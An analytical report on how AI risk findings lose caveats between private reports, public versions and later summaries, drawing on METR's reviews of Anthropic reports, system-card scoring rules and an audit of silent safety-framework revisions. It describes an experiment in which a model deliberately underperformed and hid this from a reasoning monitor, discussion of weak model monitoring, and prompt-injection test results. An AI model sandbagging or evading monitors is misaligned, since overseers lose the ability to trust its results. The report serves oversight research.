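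A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that tested what officials or judges understand when they read AI evaluation results. A related paper, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), presents a dashboard of test results for use with the EU's Code of Practice. In a small survey, users were asked whether they understood what the displayed score represents, and their average agreement was 4.33 out of 5. But they were rating their own understanding, and people who misread "very likely" would presumably have rated theirs highly too. In interviews for *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI tests, policy specialists said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have limited time for technical detail. The extra time regulators have to study results, compared with ordinary readers, may therefore be less than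 it seems.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that people consider a news article less accurate when it is labeled as AI-generated. That label concerns who wrote the article, so the finding provides little evidence about how people would read a rating of a model's danger.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This risk is roughly that a model acts against its developer's intentions where the consequences could be severe. The full risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new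 alignment concerns* (2026), so many people will know only the rating.

If readers interpret "low" as the climate volunteers interpreted "unlikely", they may learn nothing from the missing "very". Axios avoided this problem by printing the old and new ratings together, which makes the direction of the change obvious. But the words alone don't show the size of the change. They could describe a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and a regulator might respond very differently to the two.

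A risk can also rise while its label stays the same. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Another risk document from Anthropic gives the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. A summary that kept only "very low" would omit the increase, and Gemini tended to drop this kind of qualification.

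None of these experiments tested how people read "low risk" in a report about AI, and it could affect readers differently from "unlikely". Risk combines probability with severity, so "low risk" could mean a very small chance of a catastrophe or a larger chance of something milder. Readers might overestimate the probability, as they did with "very unlikely", yet still think mainly of reasons why the harm won't happen, as they did with "the likelihood is low".

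The experiments support putting numbers beside the words, but this is harder for misalignment than for unemployment. Statisticians can calculate the sampling error in an unemployment survey, but any estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe depends heavily on judgement, and a narrow range would imply more knowledge than anyone has. A wide range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, would show readers how uncertain the experts are. If even that is too speculative, a developer could say whether it thinks the risk has risen slightly or tenfold since the last report.

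## What private and public versions of the same risk report show

When an official's summary of a test differs from the developer's account, the cause is often unclear. The official may have seen other evidence, written months later or simply disagreed. The cause is clearer when the private and public versions of a risk report differ. The same company writes both from the same evidence at about the same time, so any difference comes from preparing the document for publication. But this comparison requires someone outside the company to read both versions.

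In nearly all the known cases, that outsider is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, usually with access to material the public can't see. The most revealing comparison comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers the models the company had by 15 July, including the then-unreleased Model 2.

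The public knows the private version only through METR's descriptions of it, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from those descriptions before METR published them. For its November reviews, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Readers should therefore learn of any important gap, though not necessarily what was removed.

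### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic expects it to be, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

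In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

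The best guess is below 2 in both versions, so the public sentence may well be true, but it leaves out the company's doubt. If "more likely too high than too low" meant odds of 60 to 40, the true figure would have a 40% chance of being above the best guess and a slightly smaller chance of being above 2. Few people who read "not yet" would expect the company to think the chance was nearly that high.

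METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It would also have been shorter, so brevity can't explain Anthropic's choice. Trade secrets don't easily explain it either, since a competitor would learn little more from "roughly two" than from "significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but added, "we think it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The disagreement is about whether the early warning should have been triggered.

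For nearly twelve weeks the public had only Anthropic's wording. On the day the report came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. This was a fair account of the public version, from which the journalist could not have recovered the missing sentence. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

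Some of the difference between "not yet" and "already" comes from the passage of time, and some may come from what is being compared. Benzinga's article compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold compares progress with an earlier period. METR later estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If that means 80% of the added speed, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI was multiplying the speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. "Twice as fast as before" and "not yet twice as fast as without AI" could then both be true. This only partly defends the public sentence, because in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that it had exceeded "this factor of 2", whichever comparison it had in mind.

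### The misalignment rating

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents. It noted in the public version that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". An incident can raise a rating by showing that models behave worse than expected or that the company knows less about them than it thought. A regulator would want to respond differently in each case, but the higher rating doesn't show which one applies.

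The "low" rating summarises a long argument. According to the report's contents page, Anthropic defends eight main claims, most of them hedged. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are fairly independent. If each reason cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their starting value, four independent reasons would cut them to 1/81, while four that all depended on the same tests would cut them only to about a third. The rating doesn't show where the argument falls between these extremes.

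METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October, working only from the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

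That reason matters as much as the verdict. Safeguards that kept the risk low might also keep it low for the next model, but if the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion holds only until a more capable model arrives. An official who files the review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" leaves out what a later reader would need to judge when that conclusion stops applying.

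After reading the private version, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their opinion changed because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. The overall rating was "low" in both versions, so anyone who compared only the ratings would have concluded that nothing important had changed.

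Anthropic had a sensible reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of where monitoring fails could help a person or a model evade it. But a developer can state that it has withheld examples and that they make a safeguard look weaker than the published evidence does. This would give an attacker almost no help, and other readers would know which way to adjust their view. Readers of the August report got this information from METR two months later.

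Comparing the private and public versions of a report can't reveal a fact that the developer didn't know. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in a safeguard that it had failed to notice for eleven months. During those months, even the full private assessment would have contained the same mistake as the public one.

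Even the history of the ratings is hard for outsiders to follow. The same article reports that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models now score near the top of its best tests and the results no longer distinguish between them. But METR wrote that the February report argued this risk was "very low". Anthropic may have changed the rating between the two reports, or the author may have missed the change.

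### The earlier reviews

METR's first comparison of this kind was more favourable to the developer. Bowman and colleagues wrote the 2025 pilot report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on, and published it with an internal review and METR's review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public would miss. They agreed with Anthropic's assessment, considered the redactions justified, and judged that the missing text would not change a reader's mind.

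In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR again received an unredacted version, which contained five passages missing from the public one. It also had evidence from outside the report, including its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete and early results from several unpublished tests. This evidence matters because a reviewer who reads only the private version can find what the developer removed, but may miss the same problems the developer missed.

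The value of separate evidence became clear in May. Anthropic's February risk report had put the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development at very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

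Anthropic also made a mistake in its summary by counting one person's blank answer as a "no". Readers of the summary would have no way to catch this error.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to rely on. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it, and a one-line summary of the review could mention either one alone and still be accurate.

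Both spring reviews exist in two versions because Anthropic revised its reports in response and METR then reviewed the revisions. METR recommends reading the original May review because it covers the risk report as Anthropic first wrote it. Someone who read only a corrected report would not know that the survey had contained a mistake. The update, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also draws on non-public evidence, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR therefore agreed with the conclusion without endorsing the omissions, whereas in October 2025 it had endorsed them too.

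### A conclusion without most of its evidence

Alongside its November review of the risk report, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

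METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this material because it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and flagged other gaps where they occurred in the text. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

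The largest piece of evidence left public is a trend in test scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests.

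On the published evidence alone, the speed-up could be barely noticeable or nearly threefold. METR judged that it was about twofold and that AI was responsible for most of it, drawing on material the public can't examine. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is another case of uncertainty absorption, but here an outside reviewer is doing it and has no choice.

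The redactions also hid a disagreement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. A second opinion helps most when evidence is ambiguous, and nobody outside the two organisations can offer one, although publishing the material would arguably have settled little.

The conclusion was short enough to repeat easily, and it changed quickly as people repeated it. AP (2026) gave a one-sentence version in the description attached to its article, Cotra discussed it the next day, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarised it three days after that in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

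| Account | Speed-up | Compared with | Progress in what |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | March 2024 to October 2025 | Well-specified tasks |
| AP | About 2 | A year ago | AI systems |
| Cotra | About 2 | The previous twelve months | Capabilities |
| Mowshowitz | About 2, "CI ~1.3x-3x" | March 2024 to October 2025 | Capabilities |

All four accounts kept the number, but only METR's includes the restriction to well-specified tasks, which a tester can easily grade. AP also changed the point of comparison to a year before its article. That was November 2025, when the faster trend had already begun, so a literal reader would think that progress had doubled again since then. Mowshowitz called the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI" (confidence interval), which suggests that somebody calculated it, but METR's staff had offered it as a judgement. The interval they calculated,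 1.5 to 2.8, was for the test scores.

Outsiders can still check whether the conclusion is consistent with the remaining facts. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup must come from the multipliers. If they used to provide a share s of the growth, they must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall growth rate. That is 3 times as fast if the share was a half and 2.5 times if it was two-thirds, both within the range of 2 to 3 times that Cotra allows for.

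Finding multipliers takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays the same, finding multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but METR treated these polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Cotra's range is also so wide that many poll results would have fitted it.

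Elected politicians have had no better access than newspaper readers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text of METR's study. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

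Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons for not publishing something don't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne has the better argument here, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what rival developers might learn, not what a committee might. Fear of a leak would be a relevant objection, but White doesn't mention it in the letter.

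A more general objection to leaving the evidence with a trusted reviewer is that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The study of how people could lose control of AI is young, developers don't make structured claims that others could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. If that is right, a confidential copy would help Byrne's committee but would do much less for the engineers who have to decide what counts as good evidence.

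### Which way the changes lean

The three clearest discrepancies in Anthropic's reports all made the published text more reassuring. The public version left out the chance that the speed-up exceeded 2 and examples that made monitoring look weaker, and the February survey summary replaced a blank with what was presumably the comforting answer. Decoupling predicts this pattern, but there are only three cases. If each discrepancy were equally likely to make the text more or less reassuring, all three would make it more reassuring one time in eight. Reviewers are also more likely to report an error that hides a danger than one that exaggerates it.

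A company that isn't trying to look good, and redacts only what is truly sensitive, can still publish a version more reassuring than the original. Details about weak safeguards would help an attacker, and details about how fast research is going and why would help a competitor. These are also the facts most likely to worry a regulator. This explanation fits the monitoring examples and the November study well, but it doesn't fit "not yet by a factor of 2", because a franker phrase would have revealed very little.

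Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which is partly to its credit, since outsiders can find discrepancies only in private reports they have read. The main comparison with other companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

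That is a much better result than the November study's, possibly because evidence about whether agents might misbehave is worth less to a competitor than evidence about how to speed up research. The terms also differed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2026 review altogether, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information and did so heavily, but METR had seen far more. A review may therefore have few redactions because the developer was open, or because the reviewers never saw the material it would have wanted to remove.

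## What audits of published safety documents found

Audits of published safety documents don't require the developer's consent, so they cover many more companies than comparisons of the private and public versions of a risk report, which do require it and so far nearly all concern Anthropic. An auditor can check whether a reader would find a condition in the published text, but usually can't tell whether the writers knew about it or whether a regulator received a fuller copy.

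### Research papers

Many safety claims start in research papers, and if a paper leaves out a condition on its claim, that condition is hard to restore later. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) for five features. Nine papers had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met the standard for transparency, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack study of its main claim.

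This was a pilot with one coder, and its 95% intervals are wide, at 0 to 28% for independent verification and 60 to 98% for stated limitations. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would still include none about 11% of the time. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common, which seems right, although Navaie was the coder and also proposes a code of research norms that would require it. A larger study with two coders is under way. Timing must explain part of the zero, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of a result that nobody else has seen. But researchers can ask an outside team to attack or audit their work before publication.

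The nine papers that stated their limitations met a standard that Navaie calls deliberately low. Navaie also scored eight papers against a stricter standard, which included quantifying residual risk, and they scored close to zero. An official summarising this literature will therefore usually find a caveat to copy, but rarely one precise enough to affect a decision.

### From test results to labels

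System cards contain more numbers, but the labels based on them depend on rules for combining and scoring results. OpenAI's 2024 rating of GPT-4o as "Medium" for persuasion combined a text result that marginally reached medium with a low voice result. Samadi reports that the voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people about US Senate races that pollsters considered safe. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips.

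The overall rating followed the higher of the two results, which is sensible for a warning system because anyone trying to manipulate voters would choose whichever mode worked better. But the label would have been the same if the voice result had also been medium, or if the text result had been well above the threshold. The rule also produces more false alarms as the number of tests grows. If a model is just below the threshold on two independent tests, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly putting it above, there is a 51% chance that at least one will.

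An important choice in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was how to score refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal on a biology test doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to get what it calls a "conservative upper bound" on the model's ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran other biology tests for the same card, excluded refused questions.

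The table below applies three scoring rules to the four tests that OpenAI used for its "High" threshold in biology. OpenAI published the scores in the first and last columns. The middle column is calculated from those scores, assuming that every refusal counted as wrong in the unadjusted score.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals dropped | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
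| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The scoring rule changes the outcome of only one test, which covers tacit knowledge (the kind people normally pick up in a laboratory). The test has 60 questions, and the scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Astra falls below the threshold only if refusals count as wrong, which is the hardest rule to defend in a test of ability. The "High" rating probably didn't depend on the rule, because Astra passed two of the other tests under all three rules and OpenAI describes the rating as precautionary.

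The rule causes more trouble when someone compares models over time. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so better safety training can look like an increase in dangerous knowledge. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in its scores mostly to safety training. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, agrees that the jumps are probably artefacts, and its author lowered their estimate of Astra's abilities. A regulator who charted only the adjusted scores would see a sharp rise in risk that OpenAI doesn't believe occurred.

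Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, describes the rule as a choice between crediting a model with an ability it lacks and missing one it has. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible and partly disclosed, but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical decision, and proposes a public taxonomy of such judgement calls. The criticism is a little hard on OpenAI, which published both scores and gave its reason. But the company had an alternative, which it used when testing for the higher "Critical" level in biology. In those tests it also ran a version of Astra trained not to refuse, which largely removes the ambiguity.

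Thresholds involve judgement too. The 36.4% threshold for unpublished protocols is the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts, so it depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best people in a small group. Astra scored 12 points above it even without the adjustment, but a closer result would have depended heavily on which experts took part.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives another reason for caution about all these scores. Researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, versus nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it hid anything in the biology tests. But it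 makes a low score less reassuring, and anyone who copies only the biology results will leave out this caveat.

Percentages based on few cases can also mislead. Samadi examines Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 against prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In one mode, turning on the safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attack from 12.0% to 8.0%, but the share of goals that attackers achieved at least once in 200 attempts rose from 42.9% to 50.0%. Samadi rightly warns against saying that the safeguards always help. But the test probably had only 14 goals, since these two percentages, and the 64.3% in the same results, match 6/14, 7/14 and 9/14. The rise may therefore be a single extra success, which is too little evidence to say that the safeguards made things worse.

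### Reporting standards

Several groups have proposed standards that would make such details compulsory, or at least expected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. For full marks, a developer must state which model version it tested, which safeguards were active, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test, how uncertain the result is, and how humans did on the same questions (or why no human comparison was feasible). It must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

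McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information published somewhere else. If a developer uses a well-known test and omits the human scores because they are in the original paper, it gets no points for them. This is strict, but it directly addresses the problem of results getting separated from their conditions. Developers can leave hazardous details out of the public report without penalty if they show them to an independent body that confirms this in the report.

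The criteria cover only the reporting, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model is safe, or even that the tests were any good. A developer could get full marks for an honest description of a badly designed test. To find unclear wording in the criteria, five people used a near-final version to grade two real model reports.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed a shorter form and tried to fill it in for three models from public documents. For the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six sets of questions, so readers could not tell whether the model did badly on one of them. They found no safety results for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base or Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, and no outside risk assessment for any of the three. In its announcement, Google said that its Responsibility and Safety Committee had reviewed the Gemini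 model, but not what the committee had found. Three models are too few to represent the industry, and one of them was a small base model, for which developers may see less need for safety tests.

*Evaluation Cards*, a separate project with a similar name, attempts the same kind of review for 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, most of them from ordinary capability tests. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside group both reported results for the same model on the same test, the developers' entries included, on average, 0% of the basic settings, and the outside groups' included 16.6%. Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party. When different organisations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

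These figures describe a database, and some of the gaps may come from how it was built. Contributors who copied a score from an announcement may have left out the settings, even if the developer had published them in a technical report. The project also found that the median test had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation (3 of 28 fields). But the tool that fills in the descriptive fields had produced a card for only 211 of the 635 tests, so the median test almost certainly had none. The 10.7% therefore reflects the tool's coverage as well as documentation quality.

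Like the reporting standards, the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether developers disclose certain kinds of information. It was published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Zhu summarises the trend in its scores as an initial improvement followed by a decline. A developer could score well by publishing a safety framework, then change it without saying what had changed.

### Counting silent revisions

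Zhu defines a silent revision as a material change to a safety framework that the developer's own account of the revision doesn't identify. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. A commitment is any statement of what the developer will, should or may do. A change is material, rather than just a rewording, if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result.

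For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's changelog or announcement alone. There are three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog states that its response to high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction.
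- **Silent.** OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving only a discretionary clause on outside testing. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

Zhu then calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the developer. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is 252/392, or 64% (95% interval 59 to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30% (26 to 35%).

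The other four revisions were by xAI, which published no account of any of them. Zhu excludes them from both rates because there was nothing to compare the changes with. This definition is reasonable, but it means the developer that explained least has no effect on the result. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

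| Revision | Words in account | Separate items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
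| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

A long explanation of a revision can still leave out changes. Anthropic wrote over 14,000 words about version 3.0 and explained why it was loosening commitments to act alone, but didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind identified a larger share of its changes in 358 words about version 3.1. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less (a rank correlation of −0.58, compared with −0.24 for length), but with only eight revisions, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

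Some of the changes affect how anyone would later judge a test result. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research once gave "2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", though the announcement described the company's definitions as "sharpened". METR and Anthropic could argue about whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 2 because Anthropic's framework contained that number. Outsiders have much less basis for disputing a company's judgment when its framework gives no number.

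Even the version number isn't always reliable. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without giving it a new label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But by late March 2025, Meta had changed its version 1.1 to cover only models that exceeded existing frontier capabilities, whereas it had previously also covered models that matched them. Two people could quote their copies of version 1.1 accurately and still disagree about whether it applied to a particular model.

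OpenAI handled changes to the Astra system card better, adding a dated note for each one after it published the card on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it expanded the discussion of limitations to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. Readers can follow these changes, but anyone who quoted the card before the 9 September change may have repeated a claim without the later caveat.

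### Whether bad news disappears more often

Across all twelve revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and 75% of these became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, more than half of them in Meta's version 2 and Anthropic's versions 2.0 and 3.0, so it doesn't measure whether the frameworks became weaker overall, or by how much. With the new commitments included, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

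In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Decoupling predicts this pattern, but structural secrecy alone does not. By a standard test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the test treats every change as independent, and changes in the same revision are not. Comparing whole revisions is safer. Weakenings were harder to find in seven of the eight, and if either result were equally likely in each revision, seven or more would turn out that way 3.5% of the time. However, several of these revisions had only two to four strengthenings, so judging a single change differently could reverse the result for a revision.

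On the lenient rate, the difference nearly disappears, as developers said nothing about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They more often named the subject without making the change clear when the change was a weakening (37%) than when it was a strengthening (22%). A typical example is "Adjusting the update cadence". A careful reader of that phrase would at least know where to look, so it fits an attempt to hide the change less well than silence would.

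Developers failed to fully announce 62% of their new commitments. A company that wanted to impress outsiders would presumably publicize its new promises, so structural secrecy, which should affect good and bad news alike, explains these omissions better than decoupling does. The study still gives modest support to decoupling as an explanation of the difference in disclosure between good and bad news. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be champions of the new material.

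### How far to trust the coding

Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did most of the coding. Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Two more Claude models then coded a sample of 50 cases. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions.

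Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, and they had little effect on the totals. On the same sample, the two models' coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's. The lenient rate was 53% in an earlier round of coding and fell to 30% after Zhu re-examined disputed cases and applied the rule on partial announcements more broadly. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so readers can be more confident in it. Models from the same family may also make the same errors, which comparing their coding would not reveal.

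The result also depends on what counts as one change. If a developer splits a commitment into three and describes this in a single vague line, it is counted as three partly announced changes. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section of the framework, counting a section as announced if the developer had fully announced at least one change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has done the same count for safety standards in another industry, so it isn't clear whether any of these figures is unusually high.

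### A duty to list every change

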